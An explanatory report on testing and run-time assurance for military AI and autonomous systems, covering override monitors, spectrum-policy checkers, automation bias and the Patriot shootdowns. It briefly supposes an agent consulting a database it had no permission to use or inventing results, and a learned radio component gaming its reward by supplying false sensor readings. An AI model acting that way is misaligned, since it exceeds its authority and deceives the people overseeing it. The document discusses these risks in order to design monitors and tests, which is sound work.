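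In its annual report for fiscal year 2024, DOT&E also said it expected to publish a manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems by early fiscal 2025, which began in October 2024. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) took effect on schedule, on 9 December 2024. It sets out responsibilities and procedures for operational testing and for live-fire testing, which examines how well systems survive attack and how much damage their weapons do. It implements a general policy, the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), which took effect the same day. The manual may soon change, because in March 2026 DOT&E, which had been ordered to cut its staff the previous year, announced plans to overhaul test policy, guidance and manuals.

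### Agents that choose their own inputs

AI agents such as those in the Pentagon's Agent Network are harder to test than a recogniser or a radio. In their August 2026 paper, Richard and colleagues divide the case for confidence in a system into three parts: a claim (such as "the agent stays within its authority"), the evidence for it, and an argument that connects the two. They consider the argument the weakest part for agents. A test report may be accurate and complete yet give little reason to expect the same behaviour in service.

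One of their scenarios shows how grouping similar cases can go wrong. An agent proposes moving a maintenance team to a different support area and, an hour before the main force attacks, moving the unit that protects that force. A tester who classes both as "unit reassignments" might examine only the first. The units and data sources are finite, but nobody can list every plan an agent might build from them.

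Agents can also interfere with a controlled comparison. Suppose testers want to know how fog affects an agent's picture of shipping. The agent may query different sensors in fog than in clear weather. If its picture gets worse, testers can't easily tell whether the fog or the choice of sensors was responsible.

Testers who judge only an agent's final plan can miss failures in the steps that led to it. The agent may recommend a sound plan after consulting a database it had no permission to use, or after inventing a result that happened to be right. Testers therefore need to examine the full sequence of steps. Because an agent can produce different plans for the same problem, Richard and colleagues suggest measuring how much the plans vary instead of requiring identical answers.

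An agent with a memory can change without a declared update, so Richard and colleagues also propose setting conditions under which test evidence expires and naming someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty. Evidence might expire when the agent gets a new data source or has stored a certain number of memories, though nobody has yet established what that number should be.

Their conclusions come from public documents, mostly American, British and NATO ones, and from reasoning about how agents work. Classified programmes may have solved some of these problems already.

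### Test first, or field a few and watch

Testing before fielding protects the people who would otherwise discover a system's faults in combat. DOT&E reports that thorough tests still reveal important shortfalls that developers can fix before fielding. In 10 of its 28 system evaluations in fiscal year 2025, however, DOT&E could not fully assess performance because early fielding and early tests had supplied too little data.

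The opposing view is that no test range reproduces a war, and that a small, closely monitored deployment shows how a system copes with real weather, users and enemies. The companies GAO studied release a basic version of a product and improve it in cycles. Richard and colleagues argue that some evidence about agents can only come from service, which means the decision to field them has to be revisited during use. DOT&E itself plans to use data from the early operational use of new systems. Each side can accept the other's evidence, but they disagree about how much of it a commander should have before the first real mission.

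Field use can produce reliability data quickly, but any failures happen in real operations. A hundred drones that each fly once a day would complete 2,995 flights within 30 days, enough to show 99.9% reliability if none failed. But if their true reliability is 99%, about 30 flights will fail in that month. That may be acceptable when a failure means a lost video link, but not when it means an attack on a bus.

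Monitoring can also be slow to detect a decline. Suppose a unit expects one failure per 100 flights and investigates when it records four or more. Chance alone would trigger an investigation in about 2% of 100-flight periods. If snow tripled the failure rate to 3%, the unit would investigate in only about 35% of such periods. These figures assume that the unit records every failure. A radio can log its lost packets, but a drone that destroys the wrong truck may report a success, and perhaps nobody will visit the site to correct the record.

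Running a new model in shadow mode avoids part of this dilemma. A recogniser can label real images from the front while analysts check its labels, and its errors do no harm because nobody acts on them. The method works less well for a jammer or a flight controller, because their actions change what the enemy or the aircraft does next, and testers can't observe those effects if the system isn't allowed to act.

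Learning through limited fielding is easiest to justify for functions whose failures are easy to detect and reverse, such as choosing a radio channel when a fixed backup is available. It is hardest to justify for selecting targets, because a mistake can kill people before anyone recognises it.

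## Limits enforced while the system runs

Some failure rates are too low to demonstrate by testing. The strictest standard in commercial aviation is one failure in a billion flight hours, as Hobbs, Mote and colleagues note in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a tutorial from the US Air Force Research Laboratory. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 3 billion flight hours without a failure. With run-time assurance, engineers avoid this problem by leaving the learned controller unproven and adding a separate, simpler mechanism that overrides it when the system nears a safety limit.

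### A monitor, a backup and a switching rule

The learned controller steers most of the time, although nobody has verified it. A monitor checks the vehicle's state and the controller's latest command. A backup controller can carry out a simple manoeuvre that engineers have verified, such as braking to a stop. A switching rule then determines which command reaches the vehicle. In *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022), the rule is

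u_act = u_des if the predicted next state is safe, and u_b otherwise

where u_des is the learned controller's command, u_b the backup's command and u_act the one the vehicle carries out.

A state is safe here only if the backup can still keep the vehicle inside the limit from there. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. It hasn't hit anything, but it is already unsafe because no brakes can stop it in time.

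The monitor doesn't depend on how the learned controller works, so engineers can retrain the controller without verifying the monitor and backup again. The limit should hold even if the controller keeps learning in the field, provided that the vehicle and its sensors behave as the engineers assumed. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls run-time assurance the most likely near-term path to certifying advanced controllers. Run-time assurance still requires a good controller, because one that constantly triggers the backup may stay within its limits but will never finish a mission.

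### Working out when to switch

Suppose an uncrewed ground vehicle is heading for the edge of a minefield at 20 metres a second. The monitor and brakes take half a second to respond, and the vehicle then slows by 5 metres per second squared. The distance it needs is

vt + v²/2a = 20 × 0.5 + 20²/(2 × 5) = 10 + 40 = 50 metres

so the backup must take over at least 50 metres from the edge.

A 15-metre error in the position estimate can put the vehicle inside the minefield even when the monitor and the backup both work as designed. If the vehicle is closer to the edge than the monitor calculates, the true distance is 35 metres when the estimate is 50. The vehicle covers 10 metres before the brakes respond, which leaves 25 for braking. It crosses the edge at √(20² − 2 × 5 × 25), or about 12 metres a second, and stops 15 metres inside the minefield.

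If engineers know that the error can reach 15 metres, they can move the switching point to 65 metres. Or they can keep it at 50 and limit the vehicle to about 16 metres a second, so that it can stop in 35 metres. The first choice reduces the ground the vehicle can use, and the second reduces its speed. The stopping distance also depends on braking. On mud that cuts braking to 3 metres per second squared, the vehicle needs about 77 metres even with a perfect position estimate. A fixed margin is therefore risky where an enemy can jam satellite navigation or the ground varies, and a better monitor widens its margin as its estimates get worse.

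The simplest switching rule can also make a vehicle jerk. The backup controller brakes until the vehicle is slow enough to count as safe, the learned controller accelerates again, and the cycle repeats several times a second. Engineers can prevent this by latching the backup, which keeps it in control until the vehicle meets a separate release condition, such as coming to a complete stop.

### Overrides on military aircraft

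The best-tested military example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which overrides human pilots. It continually predicts the path an F-16 would follow if the aircraft began to recover at that moment. When that path touches the stored terrain profile, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g, according to the U.S. Air Force.

In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. By May 2020 the system had saved 10 pilots and 9 F-16s, according to a Lockheed Martin count that Defence Blog reported.

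Tests of Auto GCAS that ended in 2010 covered 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, according to the U.S. Air Force. If those recoveries were independent and typical, the failure rate is below about 0.2% with 95% confidence. But this count alone doesn't show how often the system would fail to start a recovery. Auto GCAS relies on GPS and a digital terrain database, as the Air Force Research Laboratory explains, so an error in either could delay a recovery or trigger one unnecessarily.

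The developers ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, and only then prevent collisions. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off, which would leave them without its protection. Test pilots dived at the ground and pulled up when they were no longer comfortable waiting, to find out how late the system could act. The developers used the results to set a limit of 1.5 seconds before the last moment when a recovery would still clear the ground. An F-16 at 400 knots covers about 300 metres in that time.

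Avoiding other aircraft is harder than avoiding the ground because aircraft move. The F-16's ground-avoidance system has one manoeuvre, while a related system for avoiding mid-air collisions considers nine. The Air Force has since combined the two systems, as Weber reports in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024).

In September 2024 the X-62A, the modified F-16 from the dogfighting tests, flew with an override that takes control gradually. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe how it mixes two commands:

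u = (1 − λ)u_pilot + λu_backup, with λ = e^(−βh)

Here h is the remaining safety margin, and β sets how sharply the backup takes over as the margin shrinks. With h in metres and β at 0.1, the backup supplies less than 1% of the command when the margin is 50 metres, 37% at 10 metres and all of it at zero.

The test pilots tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. The override completed all 14 test points, and the aircraft stayed within its altitude and position limits. The g-force went over its limit by fractions of a g because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than the override's simplified model. The aircraft also bobbed up and down when a pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit. Fourteen successes would show a reliability of only about 81% at 95% confidence, even if they had been repeats of a single task.

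### Overrides for learned controllers

Auto GCAS and the 2024 X-62A tests are good evidence that an override can work. However, Auto GCAS contains no machine learning, and a human flew the X-62A in those tests. A learned controller may approach a limit in ways that no pilot would.

DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme, which began in the late 2010s, aimed to keep checking learning systems during operation as well as during design. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2020), by Cofer, Amundson and colleagues, describes a demonstration in which a neural network guided a taxiing aircraft. Several different monitors surrounded the network, and the aircraft stayed safe despite defects in the network. Singletary and colleagues also count neural-network taxiing among the successes of run-time assurance, but they give no figures. The demonstration is evidence that monitors can contain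 defects that designers have anticipated, but it doesn't measure how often they would miss others. Taxiing also leaves more room for error than flight, because an aircraft on the ground can stop.

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyses a harder case, a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network flies a jet back into formation. Separate overrides would keep the jet inside its airspace and away from the lead aircraft, and a safety pilot would be ready to take over. The plan is to test the overrides with a scripted controller as well as with the network, which is sensible because a network that flies well might never come close enough to a limit to trigger them.

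### Checking a radio's transmissions against rules

A radio can have a similar safeguard. In the 2000s, DARPA's neXt Generation (XG) programme developed radios that used other users' frequencies when they were idle. DARPA's *XG Communications Program Information Briefing* (2005) divides the decision to transmit between two programs. A strategy reasoner looks for opportunities and proposes a transmission. A policy reasoner checks the proposal against machine-readable spectrum rules, then approves it, rejects it or approves it with additional constraints. The strategy reasoner could be a learned model, because the radio may not transmit without the policy reasoner's approval.

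Wilkins, Denker and colleagues (2006), in *Policy-Based Cognitive Radios*, give this rule as an example: allow a transmission if the strongest signal the radio has sensed is at most −80 dBm and the radio will transmit at no more than 10 milliwatts. (The unit dBm means decibels relative to one milliwatt, so a signal at −70 dBm is ten times as strong as one at −80.) If this is the only rule in force, the policy reasoner would give these answers:

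| Sensed signal | Proposed power | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| −92 dBm | 5 mW | Allowed |
| −70 dBm | 5 mW | Refused, because someone may be using the channel |
| −92 dBm | 50 mW | Refused, because the power is too high |
| −92 dBm | Not stated | Allowed if the power is at most 10 mW |

Regulators can certify the policy reasoner and each rule once, then change the rules without changing the radio. A radio that can't interpret a new rule gets no approval to transmit under that rule, so it loses an opportunity instead of causing interference.

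The policy reasoner enforces whatever the rule contains, including mistakes. In the paper's code for this rule, the threshold appears as −80.0E-2, which is −0.8. This may be a misprint or an unexplained unit. If the reasoner applied it as −0.8 dBm, the radio could transmit over signals about 80 million times as strong as the intended limit.

The policy reasoner also has no memory or sensors, which makes it easier to verify but means it relies on the facts the radio gives it. If a learned strategy reasoner supplies the sensor readings and earns rewards for approved transmissions, training could favour false readings. The readings should therefore come from a sensor that the learned part can't influence. Even an accurate reading may mislead. In DARPA's August 2006 field demonstration in Virginia, gullies weakened signals so much that some radios could not detect others. A radio in such a place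 may sense −92 dBm on a channel that is busy a few hundred metres away.

Another user can also start transmitting after the policy reasoner has approved a request. In *Testing of Policy-Based Dynamic Spectrum Access Radios*, Boksiner, Chang and colleagues therefore propose that someone other than the manufacturer measure how long a radio takes to abandon a channel. If a radio listens every 100 milliseconds and needs 50 more to stop, it can interfere for up to 150 milliseconds, enough to ruin several packets. The proposed tests also check whether a radio obeys rules about frequency, place and time, separately and in combination.

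The technology was later added to radios already in military service. Microwave Journal's *Shared Spectrum Successfully Demonstrates Military Radios* describes a test at an Army range in Arizona, though its claims of success come from the developer.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A drone can stay within every limit on altitude and position while its recogniser mislabels everything in the snow. To catch this, engineers can add a detector that estimates whether an input resembles the training data, and have the drone switch to a fallback when it doesn't.

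In *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2018) measured how well this works. They trained a network on small pictures of ten kinds of object, then tested it with pictures from another collection mixed in. With the threshold set to reject 5% of the familiar pictures, a detector that used the network's ordinary confidence missed 34.7% of the unfamiliar ones. Their method, which combined temperature scaling with a slight change to each picture, missed 4.3%.

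Even the better result would be hard to use on a drone. At 30 images a second, a 5% false-alarm rate produces 90 false alarms a minute. If the drone switched only after three alarms in a row, and the errors were independent, it would still switch falsely about 13 times an hour. Real errors would cluster in neighbouring images, which could make the number much higher. Pilots who would turn off Auto GCAS after one false recovery would not tolerate so many false switches.

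Results also vary greatly with the kind of unfamiliar input. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) trained models to estimate how likely a picture was. Models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to the photographs themselves, so a detector built on those estimates would have accepted the house numbers as familiar.

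Neither study used military images or radio signals, so developers would have to measure both error rates on their own data. Such a detector is a weaker monitor than an altitude check because it is itself fitted to data and engineers can't verify it in the same way. It also can't catch a familiar-looking image that the recogniser gets wrong.

### Fallbacks in combat

A backup manoeuvre has to end in a state that the vehicle can safely maintain. Hobbs and colleagues suggest stopping for ground vehicles and helicopters, and circling for fixed-wing aircraft. Both are good choices on a test range, but an enemy can make either dangerous.

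A vehicle that stops in the open is an easy target, and on a narrow road it blocks the vehicles behind it. An enemy who learns what triggers the monitor could halt a whole convoy, perhaps by placing a few strange-looking objects by the roadside.

Circling, or loitering, makes an aircraft predictable. The radius of a level turn is v²/(g tan φ), where φ is the bank angle. A drone at 25 metres a second, banked at 30°, flies a circle 110 metres in radius and passes the same point every 28 seconds, so a gunner who misses can wait for the next pass.

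Returning to base takes a drone away from danger but can lead an enemy to the launch site. It also requires enough battery and working navigation, which may be what failed. Suppose a drone is 12 kilometres from base and flies at 20 metres a second through the air. The trip home takes 10 minutes in still air but 20 against a 10-metre-a-second headwind, so a monitor that ignores wind may order the return too late. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that existing run-time checks focus on immediate dangers such as collisions. It proposes also checking whether each command leaves enough of the remaining budget to complete the mission.

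Radio silence prevents interference and makes a unit harder to locate. But a silent drone sends no video, so its operator can't tell whether to stop an attack, and a silent headquarters can't warn its troops. Handing control to a person works only if that person is paying attention and has a working link.

The right fallback can also change during a mission. Auto GCAS must not start a recovery during landing or aerial refuelling, when a sudden pull-up could cause a crash. A commander could choose a different fallback for each stage of a drone's flight, such as turning back on the way out and climbing away near the target. Each choice needs its own tests, and the drone has to correctly identify its current stage.

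### Limits that nobody can write down

A monitor can enforce a limit only if engineers can write it down and a sensor can detect whether the vehicle is near it. Altitude, speed, frequency and transmit power meet both conditions, at least while the sensors work. Combatant status does not, because a man carrying a long object may be a soldier, a farmer or a soldier trying to surrender, and telling which may depend on what he did a minute earlier. Engineers could train a model to estimate whether a person is a combatant and have the monitor check the model's score, but the monitor would then rely on the same kind of component it is supposed to guard against.

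Designers can instead enforce limits that make a wrong judgement less likely or less harmful. They can confine a weapon to an area with few civilians, end its search after ten minutes, or block attacks on anything smaller than a tank. Such limits depend on accurate information. A monitor that checked the Minab school against the main US targeting database would have let the strike proceed, because the school's entry was out of date.

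## Human supervision and the radio link it depends on

A person usually makes the judgements that engineers can't write into a monitor, such as whether someone is a combatant. That supervisor needs information about the machine and its surroundings, time to think, an understanding of how the machine can go wrong, the authority to stop it, and a working radio link. If one of these is missing, the others may be useless. For example, an operator who sees a drone turn towards an ambulance can't stop it if the radio link has failed.

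### One operator, many vehicles

Suppose one operator supervises 20 vehicles. Each raises 12 requests an hour, and each request takes 12 seconds to answer. The share of the operator's time this fills, ρ, is

ρ = (20 × 12 × 12)/3600 = 0.8

or 80%. At 25 vehicles the load reaches 100%. The queue then grows without limit, because requests arrive irregularly and the operator can never make up for a moment spent idle.

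Waits become long well before the operator is fully busy. If requests arrive at random and each takes s seconds to handle, the average wait before the operator turns to a request is ρs/(2(1 − ρ)) seconds, where ρ is the fraction of the operator's time spent handling requests.

| Vehicles | Operator's time filled | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 4 seconds |
| 15 | 60% | 9 seconds |
| 20 | 80% | 24 seconds |
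| 24 | 96% | 144 seconds |
| 25 | 100% | Grows without limit |

A drone at 25 metres a second flies 600 metres during a 24-second wait.

Real requests would probably be harder to handle than these. They tend to arrive together, because one event can affect many vehicles. If all 20 ask for help at once, the last waits nearly four minutes. The operator may also need a few seconds to recall what each vehicle was doing. Four extra seconds per request would raise the load for 20 vehicles from 80% to 107%. An overloaded operator can always catch up by approving requests without checking them properly, and the log will still record that a person approved every one.

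Designers can reduce the load by building vehicles that need operator input less often, but then the operator has long periods with nothing to do. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked for more than 35 years on air defence systems, including Patriot, which fires missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles. In *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), he recalls a general describing the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concludes from earlier research that people who monitor a reliable machine notice failures late and take longer to regain control. He considers it unrealistic to demand sustained vigilance from them.

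### Following wrong advice

Even an attentive supervisor may accept a machine's output without enough checking, a tendency researchers call automation bias. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied how readily people change their minds on a machine's advice by surveying about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom.

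Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their shape and practised five times with feedback. In each of ten test rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft with some features hidden. In most rounds, a supposed teammate then offered an opinion, and the participant could switch answers. The researchers varied at random whether the teammate was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether they described it as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether its opinion was correct.

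Participants switched in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. The researchers attribute this to beginners distrusting AI, people who know a little trusting it too much, and people who know more becoming careful again.

Switching is an imprecise measure of bias, though. It counts people who took good advice as well as those who took bad advice, and participants whose first answer matched the advice had no reason to switch. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so many of them were right to want help.

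For *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of the cases where an AI advised them, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group. About half of the advice was wrong, so cadets followed roughly 8% of the wrong advice and the comparison group 18%. The gap was about the same after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, AI background, attitudes to AI and practice scores.

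This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that military training prevents automation bias. Cadets were already much better at the task, with 77% correct in practice against 52% for the public. Adjusting for practice scores can't remove that advantage, because five rounds measure skill too roughly. The public also took the survey in 2022, before chatbots became common, and no lives depended on the answers in either group.

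Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of cases, which would make too little trust a far more common problem than too much. The figure is doubtful because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the advice merely confirmed a correct first answer, and a cadet who kept that answer had not rejected anything. The cadets played 1,180 easier rounds, and about four in nine, or 524, should have included AI advice. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include nearly all of them.

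Distrust of automated systems can kill people. In 1988 the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board after disregarding correct information from the ship's combat system. Telling supervisors to be more sceptical is therefore not a complete remedy for automation bias.

The experiment probably understates how hard it is to catch an error in service. A fielded system should be wrong far less than half the time, and a 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found more automation bias when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If one request in 1,000 is wrong, the operator with 20 vehicles will see a wrong one about every four hours, after approving nearly a thousand correct ones. The experiment also couldn't detect errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert.

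### Measuring trust

Trust is well calibrated when people rely on a machine as much as its performance justifies. Asking people how much they trust AI doesn't measure this calibration. On a scale from 0 to 1, the cadets' average trust score was 0.61 and the public's was 0.59, yet the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. Within the experiment, attitudes to AI did not significantly predict who would follow its advice.

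The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, but it made almost no difference whether the adviser was a person or an AI. The matched public sample barely responded to the description of testing. Relying more on a better-tested adviser is sensible if the description is true, but it also means an exaggerated test report could mislead the most careful users.

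DARPA said in 2021 that University of Iowa researchers had fitted a jet trainer with sensors for the Air Combat Evolution programme to record pilots' physical responses, which could indicate whether they trusted the software. Such signals are hard to interpret, since a racing heart may come from distrust or from a hard turn. Published results are scarce, and the X-62A flights don't show how much pilots trusted the agent. Safety pilots reportedly never had to take over, but the record would be the same whether a pilot trusted the agent completely or stayed ready to take over throughout. A better test would compare how often pilots intervene in situations that the agent handles well and in situations that it handles badly.

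### Patriot's automatic mode

The best-documented failures of supervision in combat involve Patriot, which the US Army first fielded in 1984. In semi-automatic mode, it recommends engagements, but a person must authorise each launch. In automatic mode, it fires unless a person stops it. According to Hawley, engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, which was designed to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft fly and mistaken identity is much more likely.

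The Army at first told units not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to manage every step. In Hawley's view, the apparent success made the Army overconfident, and it later cut crews' training and experience.

An Army briefing reported in *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) said that Patriot's tactical control officers had trained mainly for ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to track everything in the air had atrophied.

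### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. As it descended, a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radars) heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew sent an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

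The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which identified a long chain of causes. The classification criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. A second, unencrypted IFF code might have identified the aircraft, but the Patriot battery had not loaded it.

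The battery also lacked much of the information it needed because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could contact headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado if they had had a fuller picture of the airspace.

The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats but included little on recognising false alarms. If the crew that shot down the Tornado had held their fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed. US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed their rules and fired in "perceived self-defense", according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*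 (2004).

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted another check before each launch. They kept Patriot in automatic mode but told batteries to put their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status.

On 2 April, Patriot reported a ballistic missile near Karbala in central Iraq. Hawley writes that the track was false and came from electromagnetic interference between radars. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. But the system was in automatic mode, so the order caused the first available launcher to fire. With no ballistic missile to find, the interceptor homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

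Central Command's account differs in some respects. Central Command found that two batteries and the command centre had each mistaken the jet itself for a missile, and that the centre ordered the launch, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the investigation's statement that the centre ordered the battery "to launch status". That wording is compatible with Hawley's account of an order to prepare, but it doesn't establish what the officer meant.

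According to the Post, each report of a missile made the crews more confident in the other reports. Such agreement is weak evidence when both batteries use the same type of radar and the same classification software. The second look failed even though someone at headquarters had the authority to prevent the launch, because an order to get ready also gave the system permission to fire.

### What the inquiries recommended

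The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot a substantial success against ballistic missiles. Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened areas it was defending, and none caused damage or casualties. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the same 30 days, so the two mistaken engagements amount to about one for every 20,000 sorties. But because real targets were so rare, those two mistakes made up 18% of the 11 engagements by US units.

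The Board found that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and suited to heavy missile attacks, but not to airspace full of friendly aircraft. It recommended more operator control over major actions, repairs to the encrypted IFF system, and better sharing of information between air defence units. The British inquiry recommended closer coordination between airspace planners and those who ran operations. The head of RAF Strike Command added that every aircraft should confirm after take-off that its IFF was working, and that the Tornado's cockpit should warn of every kind of IFF failure.

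*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an Army Research Laboratory report, traces part of the problem to testing. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it was tracking. Developers did not fully correct the fault, and the crews' training and procedures never accounted for it. Crews practised routines instead of solving unfamiliar problems, and units often put inexperienced people in key positions. An Army board of inquiry called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

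The laboratory recommended redesigning the operators' role so that people made the final decision to fire, and giving crews more expertise. The Army later added checks to the chain of command and put incidents like those of 2003 into its training. But when Hawley revisited the subject in 2017, training was not substantially longer, and similar errors still occurred in operational tests when events did not follow the script.

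After the second shootdown, the Air Force took the more drastic step of barring Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless Air Force controllers specifically authorised the shot. A ballistic missile can arrive before anyone obtains that permission, so the rule effectively removed Patriot from the war. No more missiles came, so nobody learned what harm the rule would have caused.

### What carries over to learning systems

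The automated Patriot system used in 2003 classified objects by criteria that engineers had written, so its mistakes are not evidence about the accuracy of trained models. However, people supervising a trained model can face the same difficulties as the Patriot crews, who had about a minute to judge a classification from a machine that had usually been right and had not been told about a known weakness in it.

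A learned system would be harder to supervise in some ways. The British inquiry could read the criteria and conclude that they should have been much narrower. Nobody can judge an image recogniser by reading its parameters, so operators have to learn its weaknesses from tests and experience. If developers update the model every month, some of what operators have learned may no longer be true.

Human involvement is no guarantee against mistaking a friendly aircraft for a missile. In December 2024 the US cruiser Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 after sailors misidentified a friendly aircraft as an anti-ship missile, according to investigation findings reported in Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that another missile narrowly missed a second jet, and that the crew had just faced an attack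 that came earlier than they expected. Several factors contributed, so the case doesn't show that automation was to blame.

### When the link fails

Patriot crews sat close to their launchers, but the supervisor of a drone or ground vehicle may be hundreds of kilometres away, and an enemy can attack the link between them. *AI and autonomy in contested operations* (Daniels, 2026), a report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, advises the US military to assume that connectivity will be poor or nonexistent in most future operations. Daniels expects jamming, cyber attacks and attacks on satellites. Companies that sell military AI helped to fund the report and would benefit from this assumption, although Daniels is solely responsible for the conclusions. Jamming in Ukraine also gives good reason to take the assumption seriously.

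Losing the radio link has opposite effects depending on the supervisor's role. If a person must approve each attack, the loss prevents the attack, but if the machine attacks unless a person objects, the attack goes ahead because the person can no longer stop it. A commander who switches from the first arrangement to the second to save operators' time therefore also makes it possible for a jammer to keep operators from calling off an attack.

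A supervisor whose link is jammed often loses information before losing the ability to send commands. If interference cuts the link to 10,000 bits a second, an abort order, which might need 100 bits, would take a hundredth of a second to send, but a compressed image of 50 kilobytes would take 40 seconds. The supervisor could still stop the attack but would have no up-to-date picture to help decide whether to do so.

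Delay shortens the time in which a recall can work. Suppose a drone dives at 50 metres a second. The video takes half a second to reach the operator, who needs three seconds to recognise a mistake and respond. The order takes another half-second to arrive, and the drone needs one second to turn away. These delays total five seconds, so a mistake that first becomes visible less than 250 metres from the target can't be corrected. Better equipment can shorten some of these delays, but a signal relayed by a geostationary satellite, about 36,000 kilometres up, takes roughly a quarter of a second each way.

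Repeating an order helps when losses are random. If each attempt has a 10% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). If a jammer near the target blocks every attempt, repetition doesn't help. Radios that hop between frequencies or use directional antennas can keep some links working despite jamming, but a hill between the operator and the drone can still block the signal.

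A drone that stops transmitting to maintain radio silence can still receive a recall order if its headquarters is willing to transmit. This lets the headquarters stop the mission because of something it has learned elsewhere, such as a ceasefire.

### Abort, continue or act alone

Designers must decide in advance what a vehicle does when it loses contact. It can abort, which keeps the lethal decision with a person but lets an enemy defeat the attack just by jamming the link. A vehicle that aborts also needs a fallback, and every fallback has its own dangers.

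A drone that loses its radio link can continue within its prior orders, for example by attacking the vehicle its pilot chose, as drones that hold a lock on a target already do. A person has judged that particular target, but the scene can change after that judgement. If passengers climb out of a bus beside the target, nobody can call the drone off.

Alternatively, the vehicle can search for targets and decide which to attack on its own. Nobody then confirms that the object it found is the type its commander intended.

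Jamming creates strong pressure to let drones continue without supervision instead of aborting, because commanders gain most from unsupervised attacks when the link is cut. Suppose jamming cuts the link to 60 of every 100 drones before they reach their targets. If those 60 abort, at most 40 can attack. If they continue, up to 100 can, two and a half times as many. An enemy that sees drones always turn back when jammed also has a reason to jam more, since jamming is much less useful against drones that continue.

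Daniels sees a use for autonomy here, for instance in keeping track of targets after contact fails. But he warns that the technology has advanced faster than the authority, testing and training troops need to trust it. His recommendations include making clear who holds authority over an AI system throughout its life, testing it in battlefield conditions absent from its training, and teaching troops to use it with confidence based on evidence. The question of authority is especially pressing when a vehicle has lost contact, because whoever chose its lost-link behaviour, perhaps months earlier, may have more influence over an attack than the operator on duty.

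### Deciding before launch

A commander who expects to lose contact can still limit what a weapon does by restricting its targets, area and time. Suppose an average of three civilian vehicles enter each square kilometre every hour, and the weapon's recogniser mistakes 1% of them for missile launchers. If a drone searches two square kilometres for an hour, it will encounter about six civilian vehicles, and the chance that it mistakes at least one for a launcher is about 6%. If it searches one square kilometre for ten minutes, the chance falls to about 0.5%.

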